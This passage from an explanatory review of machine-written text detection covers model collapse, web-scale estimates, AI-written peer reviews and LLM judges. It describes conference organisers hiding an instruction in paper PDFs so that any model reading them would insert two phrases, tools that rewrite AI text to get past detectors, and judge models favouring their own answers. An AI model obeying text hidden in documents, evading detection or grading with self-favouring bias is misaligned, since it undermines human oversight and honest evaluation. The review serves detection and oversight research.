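where $\alpha$ is the share of questions in the training data and $e$ is how far training shifts a question's average score, in standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56 for single questions, if the scores follow a normal distribution. The test would then need about 155 questions if the model trained on all of them, but about 15,500 if it trained on a tenth. These figures are only rough guides, because the formula failed in all nine of the settings where Shihab and colleagues checked it directly.

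Adding up scores also magnifies any error in the comparison. If machine authorship alone shifts the scores by 0.2 standard deviations, 155 machine-written questions would look contaminated as reliably as 155 memorised ones. Shihab and colleagues therefore require that a classifier given only the text cannot tell the suspect questions from the clean ones. The two groups came from different collections in six of their own settings, and all six failed this check.

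Contamination tests make many mistakes. Shihab and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 test results were correct. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites work in which a brief stage of reinforcement learning hid contamination introduced by earlier fine-tuning. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model never trained on the questions.

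## Screening training data for machine-written text

Developers who collect new training data have to decide whether to leave out machine-written text. Much of the data comes from the web, where machine-written pages are now common, and training repeatedly on model output can reduce a model's quality and variety, a problem researchers call model collapse.

### How collapse happens

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, describe three possible causes of collapse. The first is that a model's output can omit rare words by chance. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, a model that has learned this rate exactly still has a 37% chance of never using it in 1,000 words. If the word is missing, a new model trained only on that output can't learn it, so later generations lose it too.

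The second cause is imperfect learning. A model gives some probability to text that nobody would write, and models trained on its output learn from that text as if it were real. The third cause is decoding, because a limit such as top-50 sampling removes rare words at every step.

Drayson and colleagues tested several decoding rules by fine-tuning GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a small open model from Hugging Face, on Wikipedia articles. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.) Each fine-tuned model wrote new continuations of the article passages, and the next generation learned from those continuations alone. These are the perplexities on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

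| | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| After training on human text | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| After nine rounds, always the most likely word | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| After nine rounds, top 50 words | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| After nine rounds, temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| After nine rounds, unaltered probabilities | 58.6 | 14.8 |

Collapse can make text more or less predictable, depending on how the text is sampled. In a later experiment with some human data in the training mix, GPT-2's output under top-50 sampling became more predictable to a model trained on human text. When sampled from the unaltered probabilities, the output became less predictable and drifted towards incoherence.

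### Does keeping human data prevent it?

The results above come from training on model output alone. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical model of language, that collapse always occurs in that case. But developers would normally keep the older human data and add to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the human data instead of replacing it, even though the human share keeps shrinking. If each generation adds as much text as the original human collection, the human share is a half after one generation and a tenth after nine.

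*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists when training on a mix of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, puts the harmful share as low as 0.1%.

The two sides partly measure different things. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether a model's error grows without limit over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether a mixture of human and machine-written data gives worse results than the same total amount of human data alone. Both can be right if the error levels off somewhat above what it would have been with human data. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that a fixed minimum share of human data is sufficient to prevent runaway error, but not necessary.

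*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents model collapse under standard statistical conditions, even as the human-written share approaches zero. But it also constructs artificial cases outside those conditions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Drayson and colleagues' experiments suggest that human data prevents most of the damage from training on model-generated text. When a third of the training pool was human, nine rounds of training with top-50 sampling raised GPT-2's perplexity by 7%, compared with 65% without human data. Adding text from older generations of the model made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from the human text.

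### Weighting texts by a classifier's score

Drayson and colleagues assume that nobody knows which texts humans wrote, so they use a detector's scores to decide how often each text enters the training set. Their detector is a classifier rather than a likelihood test. They trained a version of ModernBERT, a small text-classification model, on labelled human writing and the output of 27 language models. Its AUROC was 0.99 on familiar kinds of text and 0.94 on new subjects and text by GPT-4, which was not among the 27.

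The method is based on importance sampling, which makes a sample from one population resemble another by drawing some items more often than others. Consider a pool of 100 texts, half of them human:

| | Human | Machine | Chance of being human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain texts | 20 | 40 | 1/3 |
| Unusual texts | 30 | 10 | 3/4 |

If we draw texts with weights equal to their chance of being human, the plain texts have a total weight of 60 × 1/3 = 20 and the unusual ones 40 × 3/4 = 30. The sample is therefore 40% plain, the same as the human writing, although the pool was 60% plain. A filter that deleted every text more likely to be machine-written than human would have removed all the plain texts, including the 20 written by people.

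With $q(x_i)$ for the classifier's estimate that text $x_i$ is machine-written, Drayson and colleagues use the weights

$$w_i=\frac{(1-q(x_i))^b}{\sum_j(1-q(x_j))^b}.$$

If $b$ were 1 and the estimates were accurate, this would match the example. They set $b$ to about 7.5 because their classifier is biased towards labelling text as machine-written. A text with an estimate of 0.1 then has 84 times the weight of one with an estimate of 0.5, compared with 1.8 times when $b$ is 1, so the method works much more like a filter. They draw 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contains, taking at most ten copies of each.

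These are the perplexities after nine rounds with a pool that was one-third human:

| Model and decoding | Human text only, at the start | Whole pool | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top 50 words | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, unaltered probabilities | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, top 50 words | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Weighting removed more than half of the deterioration in every case, and about 90% of it for GPT-2 with top-50 sampling. When half the pool was human-written, the weighted sample gave better results than the human texts alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. Another possible reason is that the weighted sample was three times the size of the human set, so the model had more training.

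The experiment used models with 117 million and 360 million parameters, fine-tuned on one kind of text. It shows that a good classifier can substitute for missing labels at that scale, but a developer training a large model from scratch would have far more varied data.

### Keeping the text that surprises the model

Another approach filters documents by their perplexity under the model being trained, without trying to identify the author. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on the lowest-perplexity documents made model collapse worse, so they kept the highest-perplexity ones. Across three datasets and four models, this method, now called surplexity filtering, reduced collapse about as well as training on human-written documents did.

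In *No Model Required* (October 2026), Lewis Mitchell tested a similar filter without any human text. Starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in each round wrote 80 long documents and was then trained on 40 of them, and the resulting model wrote the next 80. Mitchell ran one chain of six rounds with the 40 chosen at random, and a second with the 40 that had the highest average entropy, calculated from the model's own log probabilities.

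A third chain used a measure that needs only the text. For each position $i$ in a text of $n$ words, let $\Lambda_i$ be the length of the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't appeared earlier. The Kontoyiannis entropy rate is

$$\hat{H}_K=\frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}.$$

In the eight words "the kettle sang and the kettle sang again", the first four are all new, so each has a length of 1. At the second "the", the shortest new phrase is "the kettle sang again", with a length of 4. The remaining lengths are 3, 2 and 1. The total is 14, so the rate is 24/14, or about 1.7 bits per word. Eight different words would give 3 bits per word. The measure therefore falls when a text repeats its own phrases, much as a repetitive file compresses to a smaller size.

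After six rounds, the results compared with random selection were:

| | Filter using log probabilities | Filter using text only |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct three-word phrases | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | −3% | −19% |
| p-values | 0.23 or higher | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the filter had no effect. The log-probability filter produced no statistically significant changes.

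The log-probability filter failed because the model soon predicted all of its documents about equally well, so choosing the highest scores was almost the same as choosing at random. Before any fine-tuning, the documents' average entropies had a standard deviation of 2.17, mostly because the model had learned some topics better than others. After one round, the standard deviation was 0.13.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gambetta and colleagues. Their pool included human documents, which are usually harder for a model to predict than its own output, so their filter may have worked partly by separating human text from machine text. A filter can't do that when the pool has no human documents.

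A preference for surprising text has other risks. GPT-2's incoherent output in Drayson and colleagues' experiment had high perplexity, so a filter that selects for surprise would have favoured it. Such a filter would also discard human writing that is useful because it is conventional, such as a clear set of instructions.

The evidence for the text-only filter also has limits. Each method had only one chain of training runs with this model, so the p-values reflect variation between documents, not between repeated experiments. A repeat with a smaller Llama model gave the same ranking. The comparison favours the filter because it selects against repetition and the outcomes mostly measure repetition, but a simpler filter based on repeated four-word phrases brought no benefit. The text-only filter preserved variety but not ability, as accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell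 from 73% to about 65% in all three chains.

### Machine text on Wikipedia in 2024

A developer's need for these methods depends on how much machine text is in the data. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, using Binoculars and the commercial detector GPTZero. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of articles written before March 2022, when GPT-3.5 appeared, and then tested 2,909 English articles created in August 2024.

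GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%, and Binoculars flagged 96, or 3.3%. Subtracting the expected 1% of false positives from GPTZero's figure gave a lower bound of 4.4%. Both detectors flagged 45 of the same new articles but none of the same old ones. Chance alone would produce about five shared flags among the new articles, so this is good evidence that most of the shared flags were correct.

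Binoculars may have missed more because its Falcon models had trained on Wikipedia. Old articles from the training data would look more machine-like, so keeping false positives at 1% would require a stricter threshold. Some of Binoculars' flags also reflected translation, including those on 57 Italian articles that one contributor had translated from French.

### Machine text on the web in 2026

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written vary mainly because they cover different pages. The company Graphite counts new English-language articles. Its first study used a detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). For a second study, Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, each with a false positive rate below 2%. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that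 the share of mainly machine-written articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) covers both existing and new pages. Pew sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a public web archive, and scored them with Open Pangram, a trained classifier. Pew chose the threshold to match the results of a commercial version of the classifier. At that threshold, Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT, and Pew warns that the flagged pages probably include some human writing.

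About 10% of pages in the July 2026 sample showed signs of machine writing. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that much of the coverage instead quoted the 35% figure for pages published since ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date, so the 35% figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group.

The most thorough estimate is higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, but the 17% figure is less certain because the classifier missed most machine text in languages other than English.

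Visokay and colleagues set the thresholds of Open Pangram and Binoculars to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. They then ran both detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, where they could treat almost every flag as a false positive. On real English-only pages, the false positive rate was 4.5% for Open Pangram and 3.0% for Binoculars. They corrected the final estimate with a statistical model that used these rates and the detectors' results on known machine text.

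This correction explains part of the gap with Pew, which reported the share flagged without adjusting for missed text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that their classifier would flag 13% to 19% of pages if they counted as Pew did, so some of the difference remains unexplained. Graphite's plateau is easier to reconcile with a rising total, because even if the machine share of new articles stays at half, the share across the whole web will keep rising as new pages join older ones written by people.

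Binoculars did badly on recent pages, flagging only 8% to 13% of those that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots. Mixed authorship may be part of the reason. On a benchmark of texts that people wrote together with current models, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars caught 34%.

### What a web-scale filter would remove

Suppose a developer screens a billion English pages, 33% of them machine-written. The first column below uses the false positive rate expected from Open Pangram's benchmark, and the second uses the rate on real pages. Both assume that the filter catches 72% of machine text, as it did on RAID. The third column uses figures for Pangram 4, a commercial classifier that flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught about 87% of RAID's machine texts.

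| | 1% false positives | 4.5% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine pages removed | 238 million | 238 million | 287 million |
| Human pages removed | 6.7 million | 30 million | 67,000 |
| Machine share of what remains | 12% | 13% | 6% |

The higher false positive rate hardly changes the purity of the remaining data, but it means discarding another 23 million human pages. Pangram 4 would do much better on both purity and human pages lost, but it is priced by the word, and Visokay and colleagues could afford to run it only on a small sample. RAID's texts are several years old, so all three filters might miss more of today's machine text.

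The 4.5% of human pages lost are not a random sample, so losing them could do more harm than a random loss of the same size, which would do little. Among pages from before 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of those with 500 to 900 characters and 1.3% of those with at least 1,800. It flagged 4.9% of .edu pages and 4.7% of .gov pages, compared with 3.0% of .com pages. Open Pangram flagged .com pages more often than .edu or .gov pages, and it flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its errors also clustered on particular websites, perhaps because it responded to their templates, so a filter that used it could remove most of a site.

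When machine text is rare, a larger share of the pages a detector removes is human-written. Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine text appears on about 6% of .edu pages and 30% of .com pages. Even if Binoculars caught 73% of the machine text, as it did on RAID, about half of the .edu pages it removed would be human-written, compared with 9% of the .com pages.

A likelihood filter could also remove memorised documents, such as the US Constitution, as well as standard contracts, public notices and routine technical descriptions, whose wording is conventional. Checking each kind of page separately, as NormDetect does for sections of a website, could reduce these losses if the developer has enough examples known to be human-written.

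For older material, the developer can avoid the problem by leaving snapshots from before 2022 unfiltered. Running Open Pangram on a billion English pages from that period would delete about 45 million human pages and almost no machine text. Skipping the filter would also preserve the human data that the research on accumulation recommends keeping.

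## Checking reviews, annotations and model judgements for machine-written text

AI development uses people's judgements as well as their writing. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict their choices, and then train the first model to score well with it. Conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers. These annotators and reviewers are meant to provide an independent check, which is lost if they hand the task to a language model.

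This is a problem even if the model reviews well. Suppose a human reviewer misses a flaw 40% of the time and a model misses it 20% of the time. If three people review the paper and their errors are independent, all three miss the flaw 6.4% of the time. If all three submit the same model's review, they all miss it 20% of the time, even though each review is more likely to catch the flaw than a human's would be.

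King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat strong human reviews on every measure they could construct. They also describe how the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Labels let an editor count AI reviews as one opinion, instead of mistaking three copies of that opinion for agreement among reviewers.

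### Crowd workers

In an early study of paid online work, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. They detected this with a classifier trained on human and ChatGPT summaries, rather than a likelihood test, and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text in. The sample was small, and summarising is unusually easy to do with a chatbot. In a larger follow-up the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

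Many of the ratings used to train models are harder to check. A worker who clicks on the better of two answers leaves no text for a detector to score, and the click looks the same whether the worker or a model chose the answer. The developer can still test written explanations or monitor how the worker behaves.

### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Measuring how common machine text is doesn't require a verdict on any single document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat a collection of reviews as a mixture in which an unknown share $\alpha$ is machine text. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a piece of text $x$ in human reviews and $Q(x)$ its probability in machine-written ones, the log-likelihood of the collection is

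$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big],$$

and the estimate is the $\alpha$ that makes this largest. They estimate $P$ and $Q$ from word frequencies in reviews known to be human and reviews known to be machine-written. The method therefore uses a likelihood in the statistical sense, but no scoring model computes the surprisal of the text.

Here is a made-up example with one word. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human reviews and 10% of machine-written ones, and that 190 of 10,000 new reviews contain it. The likelihood is highest when the mixture predicts the observed share:

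$$0.01(1-\alpha)+0.10\,\alpha=0.019,$$

so $\alpha$ is 10%. The word says little about any one review. A review that contains it has a 53% chance of being machine-written, and a review without it has a 9% chance. But the standard error of the estimated share is only about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 reviews it would be 15 points.

The method works with a weak signal because chance errors in different documents tend to cancel out. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so a word half as distinctive needs about four times as many documents for the same precision. Errors in $P$ and $Q$ don't cancel out. If people have picked up the word from chatbots and now use it in 1.5% of their own reviews, the true share in the example is 4.7% rather than 10%, and a larger collection would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

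Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially modified 6.5% of the review text at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference, and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

### Conference reviews in 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly classify reviews one at a time. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how Pangram Labs ran its EditLens detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. EditLens is a trained classifier that sorts texts into five levels of AI involvement. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as involving AI in some way. Pangram sells the detector, but it also ran EditLens on reviews from 2022 as a control, and EditLens classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

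That control doesn't test how EditLens treats human reviews that a model has polished. ICLR (2025) required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, and Emi notes that its guidelines allowed help with spelling and grammar. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces a detector that analyses a review's meaning, and compares it with EditLens on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers:

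| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Refined by a model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors find model involvement in more than half of the reviews, but they give different estimates of how often the model did the reviewing. The true rate for these reviews is unknown.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged about 3% of human reviews that a model had polished. That error rate can't explain the 19-point disagreement, because even if 61% of the reviews were polished, it would add only about two percentage points of false flags. Either Sem-Detect misses many fully generated reviews, or reviewers used models to polish more heavily than in that test.

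A 3% rate still wrongly flags 300 of every 10,000 polished reviews, which is serious for the people accused. Likelihood tests may do worse on polished text. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.87 on Chinese text when a model continued a human opening, but 0.63 when the model lightly rewrote a human text.

Complaints from authors offer another check. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identifies 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors accused of being AI-generated. Pangram classified 50 of them as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. The agreement is encouraging, but authors probably complained about the most obvious cases. Pangram had also put its results online in November 2025, so some authors may have seen them before complaining.

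Long documents allow a stricter rule, which requires a large share of the text windows to be flagged. The NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, because Pangram flagged a large share of their windows. Suppose a polished paper has 20 windows, each with a 3% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half the windows are flagged is about one in 12 billion. If the author's style causes either all the windows or none to be flagged, the chance is 3%. The true figure lies somewhere between these two, and we can't determine it from tests on short reviews.

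### Three measures at one conference

The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The assignment was random for a subset of papers and reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram rated 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model.

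To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They did not use a text detector. They drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. People then checked every flagged review. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

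This method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by some of these reviewers. The 1% is a minimum, because the method misses anyone who removes the instruction, rewrites the output or gives the model only their own notes, and because most of the reviewing took place after the trick became public.

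Pangram's figure probably overstates violations, because the ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers, which may leave traces of AI editing. The survey's figure could be too high or too low, since rule-breakers may have lied or declined to answer. The 15-point difference between the two policies is more reliable than either of Pangram's percentages, because false flags that are equally common in both groups cancel out.

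Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on acceptance rates or paper scores, which averaged 3.31 and 3.32 under the two policies. Emi had found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. The two results are compatible, since the permissive policy still banned reviewers from letting a model judge the paper for them, and lenient reviewers may use models more.

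### Setting a cap on false accusations

To act on a detector's flags, an institution has to choose a threshold. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago audit, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that the institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then compare how much machine text each detector misses at that cap.

They tested three commercial detectors and an open-source RoBERTa classifier, but no likelihood tests such as Binoculars. The human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and CVs. Four models wrote matching passages. These are the percentages of Claude Opus 4's texts that the commercial detectors missed:

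| Cap on false positives | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 23.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

GPTZero's sudden change comes from its scoring, which wrongly flags the same 0.71% of human texts across a wide range of thresholds. It can meet a 0.5% cap on such errors only by flagging nothing. An institution that accepts 1% false positives could reasonably prefer GPTZero to OriginalityAI, while one that accepts 5% could prefer OriginalityAI. RoBERTa missed at least 92% of each model's texts even at a 10% cap.

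The top row of the table is less certain than it looks. Pangram and OriginalityAI each had a rate of 0.05% in that row, which is five times the cap but amounts to only one wrong flag among 1,992 texts. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 human texts with no wrong flags. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the misses, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is.

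The right cap on the false positive rate depends on how many people the institution is prepared to accuse wrongly. In a collection of 70,000 human reviews, a cap of 0.5% allows 350 false accusations and a cap of 0.01% allows seven. The institution should measure the rate on its own kind of text, because the rate for some groups, such as non-native writers, can be much higher than the average. Before setting the threshold, it should also decide whether polished text counts as human.

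Detectors' error rates also depend on a passage's length and whether it has been disguised. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the genre. In most genres, GPTZero missed about half or more of the machine passages rewritten with StealthGPT, a tool that alters AI text to avoid detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of them.

### What laboratory scores miss

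A detector that passes such an audit can still fail on a different kind of text. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detection on social-media posts about disasters, which rescue services can use to find people in need. They extracted the facts from each of 3,000 real posts and had a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B write a new post from those facts. They also made a lightly proofread version of each human post and an emotional version of each machine post.

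Zhou and Zhan ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with models from five families, and asked models from four of those families to judge the posts directly. The AUROCs of these 14 set-ups ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. They then set thresholds on posts about other disasters, aiming to flag at most 5% of human posts. The best set-up caught 3.6% of the machine posts and flagged 5.5% of the human ones, so it was worse than flagging posts at random.

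The posts may contain too little evidence to show whether a model wrote them. One example reads "82 killed in Philippines by 7.2-magnitude earthquake", which a person or a model could write from the same facts. The generator had also trained on real disaster posts, so it had learned their style.

Retraining the final layer of a social-media detector raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82. But much of what the detector learned was how the researchers had built the dataset, similar to how DIRE's image classifiers had learned to tell JPEGs from PNGs. A classifier given only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links and length, reached an AUROC of 0.78 at separating the original human posts from the factual machine ones. When Zhou and Zhan removed most of these cues, the retrained detector's AUROC on that comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

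Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found a related problem in Russian text. Four models wrote articles on 45 tasks, once from a neutral brief and once with instructions to avoid typical features of machine writing. Kirichenko scored the articles with a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier, the average surprisal under an open Russian model, and a judge model. With the second brief, the first three scores moved towards "human" and the judge's score moved towards "machine". All the articles were machine-written, so these shifts reflect the change in instructions rather than a difference between human and machine authorship.

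In the same collection, a classifier given only each text's source had a median AUROC of 1, because the human and machine texts came from different places. In one example, removing the emphasis markers changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human". The words stayed the same, but the software treated different lines as headings. A high score on a test set therefore needs checking against human and machine texts that came through the same channel in the same format.

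### When a model is the judge

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, which is much cheaper than paying people, but the grades may be biased if the judge favours its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to pick out their own news summaries and to rate summaries for quality. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those by people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

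A model judge may favour its own answers because their text is predictable to it, rather than because it recognises them as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' choices between chatbot answers with people's choices. It defines the bias as the rate at which a judge agrees with people when they prefer the judge's own answer, minus the rate when they prefer the other answer. If those rates are 90% and 60%, the bias is 0.3. GPT-4 had a marked bias. In tests of models whose probabilities were available, judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them.

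A model judge that favours text predictable to it partly acts as a likelihood test. Suppose it subtracts an answer's log-perplexity from its quality. An answer with a quality of 7 and a log-perplexity of 3 gets 4 points, while a worse answer with a quality of 6.5 and a log-perplexity of 2 gets 4.5. Hiding the authors' names wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from the wording. The bias could also favour models similar to the judge, and a model trained on such grades would learn to write what the judge finds predictable.

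Newer studies offer mixed evidence on whether models can recognise their own writing. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models and found no general ability to do so, as the models tended to pick whichever answer seemed best. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that ten newer models rarely beat chance. On the disaster posts, the Qwen judge had the lowest AUROC, 0.40, although a Qwen model had written the machine posts. This is weaker evidence, because the writer was a fine-tuned version and the judge was asked whether a machine had written each post, not whether Qwen had.

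A model that prefers its own answer can be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the answers could be checked. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely to prefer them anyway. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem.

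Emi suggests that the ICLR data contradict self-preference, because papers with more AI text received lower scores. But those papers may have been worse, and people wrote many of the reviews. A fairer test would compare AI and human reviews of the same papers. For model grading, the safest practice is to check a sample of grades against human ones and to use judges from a different developer than the model being graded. Using a different developer's judges reduces the shared bias toward predictable text but doesn't remove it.

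### Telling one model's text from another's

Detecting machine text is of little use where models write nearly all the text by design, as in the logs of AI agents, which plan, call software tools and message each other. Identifying which model wrote a line is more useful. For example, it can help check whether a monitor is grading text written by a copy of itself, or whether a service has quietly substituted a cheaper model.

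The results so far depend heavily on the method. One method has several models rewrite a text and attributes it to the model that changes it least. This worked badly in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, where it picked the right one of six models 5% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six. The method could also label a text as human, which may account for many of the errors.

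Trained classifiers do far better. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell apart text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was 97.1% accurate on new texts, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal survived when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, so it doesn't come only from favourite words. The classifier needs labelled samples from every candidate model, and it would misattribute text from any other model.

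In principle, likelihood suits this task better than it suits detecting human text. The ideal test between two models, A and B, compares

$$\log P_A(x\mid\text{prompt})-\log P_B(x\mid\text{prompt})$$

with a threshold. Neither term requires a formula for human writing, and an agent's log often includes the prompt. If A wrote the text by sampling from its unaltered probabilities, the average difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token would add up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 22,000.

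The checker needs token probabilities from both models, but companies often hide these. It also has to allow for the decoding settings. Agents copy text from files, web pages and each other, so a line in one model's log may have been written by another. The two attribution experiments above used ordinary articles and chatbot answers, so their accuracy may not carry over to logs full of code, commands and copied text.
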